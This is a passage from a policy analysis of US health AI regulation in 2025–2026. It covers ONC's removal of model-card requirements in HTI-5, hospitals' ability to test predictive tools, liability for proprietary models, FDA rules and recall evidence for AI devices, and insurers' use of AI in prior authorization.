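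ONC also cited complaints from makers of certified record software that other technology companies could sell similar AI tools without meeting the same requirements, and it expected a lighter burden to promote innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination.

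ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, explains the broader reasoning. ONC wants to reduce the burden on developers and attract new ones by making it cheaper to enter the market, which it expects will give hospitals more products to choose from. It also wants to rebuild the certification program around FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging data.

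### Whether ONC was right

As Nonalgorithmic argues, the main readers of model cards were the hospital staff who choose, approve and monitor software. ONC is probably right that doctors and nurses seldom read the cards at the bedside. But one careful reader on a purchasing committee can affect thousands of patients, so how often clinicians open a card is a poor measure of its value.

The lack of published research is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Vendors didn't have to provide the cards until January 2025, and ONC proposed removing them that December. A researcher trying to show that the cards improved care had less than a year to collect data and publish the results. ONC could have commissioned a study before deciding. Its opponents had little direct evidence either.

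California came closest. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, opened an inquiry in August 2022 into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic bias in decision tools. Many hospitals told his office that important information was often proprietary and that they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Some had removed race from their data without checking whether this affected bias. The inquiry began well before HTI-1, so it is stronger evidence of why hospitals needed more information than that the cards met the need.

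The California Department of Justice also cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The survey suggests that demand for the information extended beyond regulators. However, the respondents were all members of CHAI, which is devoted to responsible AI, and people who rate transparency as important may not read model cards.

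Bonta accepted that some providers found the cards hard to use and that a card with inadequate or misleading information would not help them, but he saw this as a reason to improve the cards. He cited a 2024 settlement between Texas and a health care AI company that the state had accused of making false claims to hospitals about its products. A federal requirement to fill in a card gives a hospital or a prosecutor a written statement to check, though it does not guarantee that the statement is true.

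The vendors' complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. Under HTI-1, a health record software company had to document its sepsis alert, while a company selling a similar alert separately might not have to. Removing the duty makes competition fairer but leaves hospitals with less information about both products. ONC could not easily have extended the duty to everyone, since its certification program covers only vendors who apply. Bonta replied that ONC should not set its standards by the least regulated companies, and that certification had influence because so many hospitals relied on it.

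ONC's suggestion that other rules cover safety is the least convincing part of its case. Many decision tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. ONC also points to hospitals' duty under Section 1557, which does apply to their use of these tools, but Bonta warned that hospitals would find it much harder to comply without the cards ONC is taking away.

AMIA had proposed to HHS that oversight depend on a tool's risk. HTI-1 required vendors to disclose the same 31 attributes regardless of risk, for a scheduling model as well as a sepsis alert. A rule requiring fewer attributes for low-risk tools might have met some of the vendors' objections and kept the information that hospitals valued most.

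### What the final rule kept and what it cut

ONC changed much of HTI-5 after the comment period. It had proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria, revise seven and leave 19 unchanged. The final rule removed 14, revised seven and left 39 unchanged, Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. In *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, Landi (2026) described the result as significantly scaled back from the overhaul ONC first proposed.

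The AHA got much of what it wanted in this process, but not on AI:

| AHA request | Outcome in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep the model cards and the vendors' risk management duties | Refused |
| Keep all 13 privacy and security criteria | Granted |
| Keep support for the older document format (C-CDA) that many rural hospitals use to exchange records | Largely granted, with support extended for several years |
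| Keep the exception that lets hospitals refuse third parties who want to modify patients' records | ONC postponed its decision, so the exception remains |
| Study the effects of AI before writing it into the rules on access to health data | ONC postponed its decision |
| Allow at least 24 months for changes to certification | Mostly refused |
| Repeal Medicare penalties for hospitals that obstruct access to data | HTI-5 did not deal with them |

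The AHA warned that once privacy and security features are no longer part of certification, vendors may treat them as add-ons and charge for them. It made the same point about the older document format. ONC kept all or most of both protections. The same argument applies to model cards. If the AHA is right about how vendors behave, hospitals may now have to pay for documentation that used to come with the software, or accept less of it.

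It isn't clear why ONC compromised on privacy but not on AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the comments on model cards opposed removing them. ONC dropped 20 of its 34 proposed removals, so it was willing to change its mind. One likely reason is that the cards conflicted more directly with the administration's policy. ONC had presented the proposal as a way "to enable American innovation through artificial intelligence," and it cited presidential orders on deregulation. Removing the basic security requirements would have been harder to defend after several years of large data breaches.

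The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of electronic record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations and expected several of the changes to benefit both developers and providers. It also welcomed the delay on access to health data. The association issued its statement the day ONC released the rule, while still evaluating the text, and did not mention model cards.

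ONC estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely from 2027, discounted at 7% a year. ONC had projected $1.53 billion in its proposal, so the estimate rose slightly even though ONC removed fewer than half as many criteria as it had planned. The two calculations may use different assumptions. The total covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost vendors.

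A fair comparison would also count what hospitals spend to replace the information on the cards. If a thousand hospitals each ask Epic how it trained the same model, they will do more work in total than Epic did by answering once. Bonta accused ONC of overlooking this burden on providers.

GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit agency, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, with a few provisions taking effect on January 1. Vendors may continue to provide cards after that, because they have already written cards for existing tools and large customers may insist on them. New tools and updates are the greater concern, because a card becomes misleading when the vendor retrains the model without updating the card.

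### Whether hospitals can test the tools themselves

If vendors disclose less, hospitals have to find out more on their own. According to the AHA, 74% of hospitals have more than one team evaluating predictive AI. That is somewhat reassuring, but the figure measures who is responsible for evaluation, and a hospital with several teams could still test very little.

Surveys that asked about testing provide better evidence. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the AHA's 2023 information technology survey. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those that did got models from their record-system vendor. Among all hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals that belonged to a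 larger system, had high operating margins or built their own models were more likely to test.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, which ONC published in 2025, reported higher numbers from the following year's survey. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of these, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% after it entered use. The improvement may be partly real, but the two analyses may also have counted partial testing differently. Both depend on hospitals' descriptions of their own work, so a hospital that spent months comparing alerts with patient records and one that reviewed a vendor's slides might both report that they had evaluated a tool.

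Even in the newer data, only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with about 86% of those in larger systems. Small and rural hospitals also lagged, which is consistent with the AHA's remark about rural and safety-net hospitals. Because the testing rates exclude hospitals with no predictive tools, the high rates come mostly from the hospitals best able to test.

Testing a sepsis alert properly takes a fair amount of work. The hospital can run the model without showing staff its scores. Clinicians or analysts then decide which patients had sepsis, using a definition that doesn't depend on the model. They compare those patients with the ones the model flagged, check how early the alerts came, and repeat the comparison for different groups of patients. After a major update, they should do much of this again.

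Small hospitals have too few cases to measure an alert's accuracy precisely, and more staff would not solve this. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and the same rate of sepsis as Michigan would see about 66 cases. If the alert caught 22 of them, the hospital could conclude only that the true detection rate was probably between 22% and 45%. If ten of the patients belonged to a minority group and the alert caught three of those ten, the plausible range for that group would be about 7% to 65%. The hospital would need many years of data to tell whether the alert was biased.

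A vendor with hundreds of customers can pool their data and answer the question much sooner. This is a strong argument for asking vendors to do at least part of the testing and disclose the results, although hospitals still need to check that a tool works locally. It also supports the SBA Office of Advocacy's recommendation of national standards, since a small hospital can't create the evidence by hiring a consultant.

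Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, demand them again with each model update, monitor performance themselves, and record how often staff override an alert. This is sensible advice for a large health system, which a vendor would not want to lose as a customer. A rural hospital with only one practical choice of record system has much less bargaining power and would benefit from standard contract terms that larger buyers had already negotiated.

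### Who pays when a proprietary model is wrong

The AHA's complaints about unclear liability and proprietary algorithms are closely connected. Suppose a sepsis alert doesn't go off, the staff assume the patient is stable, and the patient dies. The family could sue the doctor for missing signs a careful doctor would have noticed, the hospital for choosing the tool badly or failing to monitor it, and the vendor for selling a defective product or failing to warn of its limits.

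The claim against the vendor is often the hardest to prove. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) examined 51 court cases in which people blamed software for physical injuries. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability law to software, and plaintiffs may have to identify a specific design flaw and show that a safer alternative was feasible. That is difficult if the model is secret, and can be difficult even for an expert with full access. Vendors may also use contracts to shift the cost of lawsuits to hospitals. Mello and Guha advised hospitals to bargain over these terms while demand for their business is strong.

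Model cards did not settle who was liable, but they could weaken either side's case. If a vendor had warned that it had not tested a score on dialysis patients, and a hospital used the score on them anyway, the hospital would be harder to defend. If the vendor had reported a detection rate of 80% and the real rate was 33%, the hospital would have written evidence that the vendor misled it. Without the cards, a hospital has less warning of a tool's limits and less evidence against the vendor, unless it gets the same statements by contract.

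American Medical Association (AMA) policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. Under the policy, an organization that requires doctors to use a tool should be liable if the doctors can't reduce the risk themselves. The developer would usually be liable for a hidden flaw in a proprietary model, but a hospital would be liable if it forced staff to follow a badly configured alert. The AHA's members may be less willing to accept liability in that second case.

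The AHA's own proposal was more modest. It called for standards on what developers disclose and included no new rule for dividing damages. Such disclosure would help courts apply existing law. When ONC removed the cards, it eliminated one of the few disclosure standards HHS already had.

### Voluntary certification and guidance

The AHA supported voluntary certification for AI vendors. This could especially help small hospitals, because one examination by a qualified body would serve many buyers.

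Whether certification worked would depend on what the certifier checked. If it only confirmed that a vendor had a policy on bias, a hospital would learn little about the vendor's sepsis alert. A more useful certifier would test the tool on data the vendor had not seen, publish the results for different groups of patients and repeat the test after major updates. This would cost more and take longer, and vendors with weak products would have a strong reason to avoid it.

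ONC certification is voluntary, but vendors seek it because hospitals need certified software for Medicare programs. A new AI certificate without that kind of incentive would depend on buyers refusing uncertified products. The AHA did not propose linking certification to payment. Such a link would make the scheme nearly mandatory, including for hospitals that wanted to use a cheaper tool or one they had built themselves.

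Private organizations have begun to fill part of the gap. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a nonprofit body that accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance with CHAI on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that health care organizations work on seven areas:

- policies and a governance structure for AI
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security and limits on the use of data
- ongoing monitoring of quality
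- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

The two organizations planned to follow the guidance with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification for hospitals and other organizations that use AI. The AHA had asked for a certification that vendors would earn. A hospital with excellent committees and training could still buy a poor model because the vendor withheld its test results.

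CHAI's model card comes closer to what ONC removed. The California Department of Justice wrote that CHAI had introduced it in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. Most of these are large organizations. With a shared template, each hospital doesn't have to write its own questions, and vendors can give the same answers to many customers. But CHAI does not penalize vendors that decline to fill in the card.

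The AMA has published a governance guide with eight steps for medical practices and health systems, starting with executive responsibility for AI. Later steps cover how to assess vendors, introduce a tool and monitor it. In its October framework, the AMA extends its guidance to AI agents. A card that describes a single prediction would be too narrow for an agent, because a hospital would also need to know which actions the agent can take without approval, how staff can stop it, and how often it has made mistakes over a whole sequence of tasks.

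## FDA rules for AI devices and monitoring after deployment

Hospitals could learn from ONC's model cards how a vendor had tested a tool, but ONC never judged the results. The FDA judges test results only for software that counts as a medical device, and mostly before the software goes on sale. The AHA wanted manufacturers to keep checking their tools after hospitals start using them.

### When software is a medical device

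Under section 201(h) of the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. A program that measures spots on lung scans is therefore a device if the company sells it for finding cancer, but not if the company sells it for teaching anatomy.

Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) lists the four conditions such software has to meet:

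1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test device, or a pattern from other signal equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

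Software with a medical purpose that fails any one of these criteria is a device. Suppose two companies sell tools that help doctors choose an antibiotic for pneumonia. Both tools check the patient's lab results and allergies, list the drugs that the guidelines recommend, and show the reasons for each. The first tool takes the diagnosis from the radiologist's written report, while the second analyzes the chest X-ray itself.

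| Condition | Tool that uses the radiologist's report | Tool that analyzes the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of images or signals | Met | Not met |
| Works with medical information | Met | Met |
| Advises a professional | Met | Met |
| Professional can review the basis | Met | Perhaps, but this can't rescue the exemption |
| Result | Exempt | Device |

The two tools may give the same advice for the same patient, but only the second company has to go to the FDA. The first company would lose its exemption if it offered the tool to patients, because the third condition covers only advice to professionals. CITI Program, a training organization, says decision support for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device.

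A sepsis alert is harder to classify. If it uses only lab results and notes, it may meet the first three conditions. It may not meet the fourth, because a nurse with a few minutes to respond may not have time to check the basis for the alert, and little of that basis may be visible if the model is proprietary.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published its earlier final guidance on these conditions in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, complained that it imposed limits Congress had not written into the law, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

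On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced that document with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is still the current guidance. The clearest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The old guidance gave developers a reason to show several options even when only one made sense. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. A tool can therefore recommend only the one antibiotic that will work against a resistant infection.

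Lawyers disagreed about how much else had changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought the changes were more than minor and found it unusual that the FDA had made them without asking for public comment. FDA Commissioner Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. The next day the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reported.

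The American Hospital Association (AHA) supported the FDA's new policy on single recommendations but worried about how long it would last. The policy relies on "enforcement discretion", which means that the FDA still considers the software a device but has chosen not to enforce its device requirements. In August the AHA asked the agency to make this flexibility permanent in its guidance. That would make the policy look more settled, but guidance is not binding, and a later commissioner could rewrite it. Only a regulation or a new law would give developers much more certainty.

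Although the AHA wanted looser rules in some areas, it objected to an FDA policy on wellness products, such as wearables that estimate blood pressure. The FDA allows these products to suggest seeing a clinician, as long as they don't call the reading abnormal or name a condition. The AHA pointed out that neither the user nor the doctor can do much with such a warning, and asked the FDA to clarify the policy or remove it. The objection is a good one, though hospitals also have an interest here because they would see many of the worried patients.

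### How the FDA reviews devices before sale

If software is a device, the review depends mostly on its risk and on whether something similar is already on the market. There are three main routes:

- **510(k) clearance:** The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.
- **De Novo:** The maker of a new kind of device with low or moderate risk shows independently that it is safe and effective.
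- **Premarket approval:** The maker of a high-risk device goes through the strictest review.

More than 96% of AI devices reach the market through 510(k), according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). This route is usually faster, but it relies on comparison with an older device, which may itself have been poorly tested. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) describes how gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next. For example, one company compares its scan reader with an earlier product, whose maker had compared it with a still earlier one that perhaps nobody ever tested thoroughly on patients.

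AI developers want to retrain their models, but a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission. To avoid one, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what could go wrong. For example, a company might plan to retrain its stroke software on images from a new brand of scanner. It would specify which scans it will use for testing and how accurate the new version has to be. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. Adding tumor detection would require a new review because the plan covered only strokes.

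The AHA made a different complaint about 510(k) in its December 2025 letter. It wrote that the process caps the number of uses a maker can apply for at one time, so a company may have to file several applications for the same technology, and that companies often pass the fees on to hospitals. The AHA proposed letting makers file fewer applications if they gave the FDA detailed plans for monitoring their devices after sale.

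### What the AHA wanted after deployment

The AHA made its main requests on monitoring in the December letter and repeated many of them to HHS in February. It suggested that the FDA could set monitoring requirements for manufacturers based on a tool's risk, ranging from periodic revalidation (retesting the tool at intervals on recent patients) to ongoing surveillance (tracking its results continuously). The AHA did not say which tools should get which level of monitoring, or how often manufacturers should retest.

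The American Hospital Association wanted the standards to include measures of performance, thresholds that would trigger further evaluation, and a requirement to tell users how the tool was performing. For example, a company might have to investigate whenever its software's detection rate fell below 85%, and warn its customers if it confirmed a problem.

The AHA also pointed to a weakness in how the FDA collects reports of harm. Manufacturers must report adverse events, but the AHA noted that the reporting form has only broad categories such as malfunction, injury and death. A model that slowly gets worse doesn't fit these well, because the software still runs as designed and each error may look like an ordinary mistake. The AHA suggested adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients the tool now serves. These fields would help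 only if somebody had already measured the drift, so they would work best alongside a duty to monitor.

The AHA also asked the FDA to minimize the burden on the people who use the devices. That will be difficult, because manufacturers need hospitals' data to check their tools. A company can often count its software's alerts remotely, but to learn which alerts were right, it needs the radiologist's final diagnosis or the patient's later records, which the hospital has. The hospital would have to extract the data, protect patients' privacy and sometimes have a clinician settle unclear cases. Reviewing a sample of a few hundred scans each quarter, instead of every scan, would greatly reduce this work but not eliminate it.

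Paragon Health Institute, a policy research group that favors light regulation, made a similar point. It argued that manufacturers and health care providers need an incentive to take part in monitoring, and that participation won't be widespread if it costs too much. Whether Medicare should pay hospitals for the time they spend on monitoring is a separate dispute.

The weakest part of the AHA's proposal is its exception for decision support software that falls outside the device definition. In December it asked the FDA to clarify that the monitoring standards would not apply to these tools, explaining that hospitals often build them for a particular problem and may use them for only six months. This is a sensible reason to exempt temporary tools, but not a permanent one that thousands of doctors use, because a model's accuracy can decline whether or not it is legally a device. By February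 the AHA had softened its position somewhat, telling HHS that guidance on non-device tools could cover monitoring and reporting.

### How false alarms can multiply

A device that tests well before sale may perform less well in use, as a calculation can show. Suppose a hospital uses software to flag head scans with suspected bleeding so that radiologists read those first. The software flags 90% of the scans that show bleeding and 10% of those that don't. The hospital takes 1,000 head scans a month, and at first 10% of them show bleeding.

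The hospital might then start scanning many more patients with minor head injuries, so that only 2% of the scans show bleeding. Or it might buy a new scanner whose images differ from the training data. Suppose the software then flags only 80% of the scans with bleeding and wrongly flags 20% of the scans without bleeding.

| Situation | Correct alerts | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false |
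|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| Bleeding becomes rarer | 18 | 2 | 98 | 84% |
| New scanner | 80 | 20 | 180 | 69% |
| Both changes | 16 | 4 | 196 | 92% |

When bleeding becomes rarer, the unchanged model flags the same proportion of healthy patients, but there are more of them and fewer patients with bleeding. A radiologist who used to see one false alarm for every correct alert now sees more than five, and may begin to ignore the alerts. The total number of alerts falls from 180 to 116, so a manager who watched only that number might think the tool had improved.

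The new scanner causes model drift in the strict sense, because the software has become less accurate on the images it receives. The company can retrain the model for the new scanner. If the patients have changed instead, it may be better to raise the alert threshold or use the tool only on patients at higher risk.

The example also helps show what the AHA meant by scaling monitoring to risk. With the new scanner and the original mix of patients, the software misses ten more cases of bleeding each month. If the company retests once a year and the hospital installs the scanner just after a test, the software could miss 120 extra cases before anyone notices. Radiologists still read every scan and would catch many of these, but perhaps later than they should. Annual testing is too infrequent for a tool like this, though it could be adequate for software that measures bone age.

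Disease prevalence also differs between hospitals from the first day of use. A company may accurately report how its software performed in a stroke center, but a rural emergency department that buys it may still get far more false alarms than it expected.

### The evidence on cleared devices

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many AI devices reach hospitals with little clinical evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) examined 903 devices and found that companies had recalled 43, or 4.8%. Half of these recalls came within about 1.2 years of the FDA's decision. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical performance study. Of those 13, four had details of the study's design, one had results by sex and two had results by age.

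The 4.8% probably understates how many of these devices will eventually be recalled. By late 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,240 AI devices, most of them within the previous three years according to the AHA, so many had not been on the market long enough for problems to appear. A recall does not always mean that a device was dangerous or that the company took it off the market, since the company may have fixed the fault with a software update.

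The figures also don't show that missing studies lead to recalls, since plenty of devices without studies have stayed on the market. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) is more useful here because it modeled which device features were associated with a higher risk of voluntary recall. Missing information on clinical performance studies was among the most significant. The paper found few formally withdrawn devices. The link between missing information and recalls is still only an association. A company that skips clinical studies may also be careless about other things, and a heavily used device may have more recalls because more people notice its faults.

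*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) matched cleared devices with entries in the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It counted each pairing of a recall and a device as one event, so a single device could account for several. It also separated devices with no reported validation from those tested on old data and those tested in a prospective trial, which follows new patients as they come in. This distinction matters because a model can do well on stored scans and still fail to help in a busy department.

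*1,357 AI medical devices cleared* reports that only three of the devices were tested on patient outcomes. Of the 1,357 devices, 1,059 are for radiology, and an outcome trial would be excessive for many of these, such as a program that only measures the size of an organ. A trial is much more reasonable for software that decides which patients doctors see first, because faster detection does not help patients if the hospital has no specialist available to treat them.

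Adverse-event reports can't fill this gap. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but someone first has to suspect the software. If a radiologist catches bleeding that the software missed, there is no injury to report. If nobody catches it and the patient dies, the family and the staff may blame the bleeding alone. A low number of reports could therefore mean that a tool is safe or that nobody has connected it with the harm.

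### Lighter or stricter review

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, responded to HHS on the same day as the AHA and argued that the FDA regulates too much software. Its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) focuses on the unclear line between exempt tools and devices. It says companies remove useful features to make sure their tools stay exempt. For example, a sepsis tool might show an unranked list of treatments instead of telling the doctor that the patient has a 20–30% chance of sepsis within 24 hours and needs antibiotics immediately.

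Reason considered the January guidance an improvement but thought it still left developers with too many fine distinctions, such as whether a prediction is too time-sensitive for a doctor to review. It also thought the guidance still effectively made sepsis prediction a device. It wanted a binding regulation that would protect probability estimates, ranked recommendations and urgent alerts, including sepsis alerts, as long as clinicians could still review them. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* warns that developers might leave the best features out of decision support built into record systems if a tool became a device merely because its analysis was good enough that doctors would probably accept it.

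The argument about uncertainty is persuasive, especially for small companies that can't afford to redesign a product late in development. Other parts of Reason's case are weaker:

- It says that watered-down tools cut doctors' expected time savings from 35% to under 15%, but does not explain how anyone measured this.
- Its list of the four conditions leaves out the one on images and signals, and adds a duty to disclose limitations that is not among the conditions in the statute.
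- It says that fully regulated devices face lengthy clinical trials, although nearly all AI devices go through 510(k), which does not require prospective testing on people.
- It cites 21 CFR Part 806 for premarket approval, but that part covers reports of corrections and removals.

Sepsis is also an unfortunate example. Independent researchers at Michigan found that a widely used sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases, and a doctor's power to overrule alerts doesn't protect patients when the model fails to issue one.

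Supporters of lighter review have better evidence on delay. The opinion article *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (RealClearHealth, 2026) cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and only 8% in the US. In another review, the FDA had authorized one of 26 digital pathology devices available in Europe and Britain. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorized for only five in the US. These numbers don't show that European patients are healthier as a result, and some of the missing devices may be poor. But if even a few of them work well, American patients are going without useful devices.

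In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt certain radiology software from 510(k) if the manufacturer already had a clearance for that type of device and met other conditions, including monitoring after sale. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limitations of monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency also doubted that one clearance proved a company could develop its next product well, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans to achieve some of what Harrison.ai wanted.

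This refusal is a bad sign for the AHA's proposal to trade monitoring plans for fewer applications. The AHA's proposal was milder, though, because it would have kept the 510(k) review and let one application cover more uses. The FDA prefers change control plans, which already offer some of that flexibility.

Some commenters on the petition wanted safeguards beyond the manufacturer. The American College of Radiology (ACR) suggested that accreditation could provide them. If imaging departments had to be accredited, hospitals would take on some of the work that the AHA wants to leave with vendors. *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) came from the National Center for Health Research, a think tank that wants strong scientific evidence behind medical products.

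The case for stricter review rests mainly on the studies of recalls and missing trials. The 2026 recall study concluded that the current review may not capture how much conditions vary in real hospitals, and called for more rigorous and transparent clinical evaluation. A stricter FDA could require makers of high-risk tools to test them on new patients at several hospitals before sale, and to publish the results by age, sex and race. This would delay some products and raise their prices, but it would also give small hospitals evidence they could not produce on their own.

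Monitoring could eventually justify a lighter review for some tools, but most of it has yet to be built. The FDA therefore seems right to refuse to trade an existing check for it now. The Cato Institute, another libertarian think tank, has proposed a version of this trade in which the FDA would refrain from enforcing its rules if developers were more open with it. The safety of this would depend on what developers had to reveal and whether the FDA had the staff to act on it.

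### Generative AI devices

Most AI devices on the market do a narrow job, such as marking a spot on a scan. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorized more than 1,000 AI devices, and most do not use generative AI, which produces text, images or audio. A generative device might draft a radiology report or answer a patient's questions about symptoms.

The usual way to test a device is to run it on a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reported that the FDA has acknowledged this may be impractical for generative AI because the range of possible inputs and outputs is too large. For example, a company can run a stroke detector on 2,000 scans and count the errors, but it can't test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask, and the chatbot may answer the same question differently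 the next day.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about what to do instead. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the subjects as risk, a "competency-based" review before sale, monitoring, files on foundation models, and AI agents. In that review, the maker would first test the device against benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. Medical schools assess students in a similar way, with written exams followed by supervised work with patients.

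The paper sorts risk by how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A program that explains a common blood test to a patient would probably be low on both, while one that orders a new heart drug by itself would be high on both. Both factors deal directly with what could happen to the patient, which gives the scheme an advantage over the device exemption, since the exemption depends partly on whether software analyzes an image.

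FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also describes several approaches to monitoring in proportion to risk, which is close to what the AHA requested in December. But the FDA has not committed to any of them. The paper states that it is not draft guidance and changes no policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. An HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance.

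AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) announced that the AHA sent its recommendations on October 19, the last day for comments. Two months earlier, the AHA had told the FDA that bias, hallucinations and drift were "not yet fully accounted for" in the device rules. It added that AI tools, especially generative ones, keep adapting as they take in new data, and it again asked for monitoring standards aimed at vendors and developers.

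Other provider groups took a similar position in October. They wanted the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis approach but asks for refinements, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay treatment and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and foundation model companies, which would bear many of the new duties. The FDA received more than 500 comments in all, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

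The provider groups' principle is harder to apply to generative AI because a device may have more than one maker. A small company might build a tool for drafting radiology reports on top of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained by another company. If the foundation model's developer updates it, the drafting tool may start to make new mistakes even though its own maker has changed nothing. That maker is responsible for the device but may not know what changed in the model. One idea in the FDA's paper is a master file, in which the foundation model's developer could give the agency confidential technical details that device makers could rely on without seeing them. This would help with the first review. For monitoring, the device maker would also need notice of each update and enough time to test its tool before the new model reached patients.

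## Insurers' use of AI and clinician review of denials

Insurers also use AI to help decide whether to pay for a patient's care. Hospitals have no say in which software insurers use, though they do choose the tools covered by the AHA's requests about devices. The AHA asked that a trained clinician independently review every recommendation to deny care, and that insurers explain how algorithms contributed to their decisions.

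### Two versions of the request

In its cover letter, the American Hospital Association (AHA) recommended that clinicians take part in decisions whenever an algorithm "may impact access to care or care delivery." Taken literally, this would cover much of what hospitals themselves do with AI, including sepsis alerts and note-writing assistants. The detailed request in the appendix covers only insurers' partial or full denials. It would not require hospitals to have anyone check their own software, although decision-support software is exempt from FDA review only if, among other conditions, clinicians can review its advice. All the AHA's evidence concerns insurers, so the narrower request is the one to assess.

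The AHA's detailed request is broader in one respect, because it asks for a clinician to review any recommendation to deny care, whether or not AI produced it. This is sensible, because using a simple checklist can lead to necessary care being denied just as using a complex model can, and an insurer could otherwise avoid the rule by arguing that its software isn't AI. The AHA did not object to insurers using AI to process requests faster. A scan wrongly refused by software may leave a patient without a diagnosis, while a wrong approval costs the insurer some money.

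The American Hospital Association (2026) repeated both requests to CMS in a March 30 letter on fraud and waste. This time it asked for independent review by a physician, which is stricter than review by a clinician because nurses and therapists are also clinicians.

### From request to appeal

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of care before the patient receives it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), 99% of people in Medicare Advantage need it for some services, most often expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires it for only a few.

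Suppose a 78-year-old woman in a Medicare Advantage plan breaks her hip, and the hospital wants to send her to a nursing facility for rehabilitation. Her request might go through these steps:

1. The hospital finds out whether the plan requires approval. Its record system may look this up automatically.
2. Hospital staff collect the surgeon's notes and the therapist's assessment, and send them by fax, through the insurer's website or electronically.
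3. The insurer's software compares the request with the coverage criteria. If the request clearly meets them, the insurer may approve it within seconds.
4. If it doesn't, the software may recommend a denial or predict how many days of care she will need. This is where the AHA wants an independent clinician.
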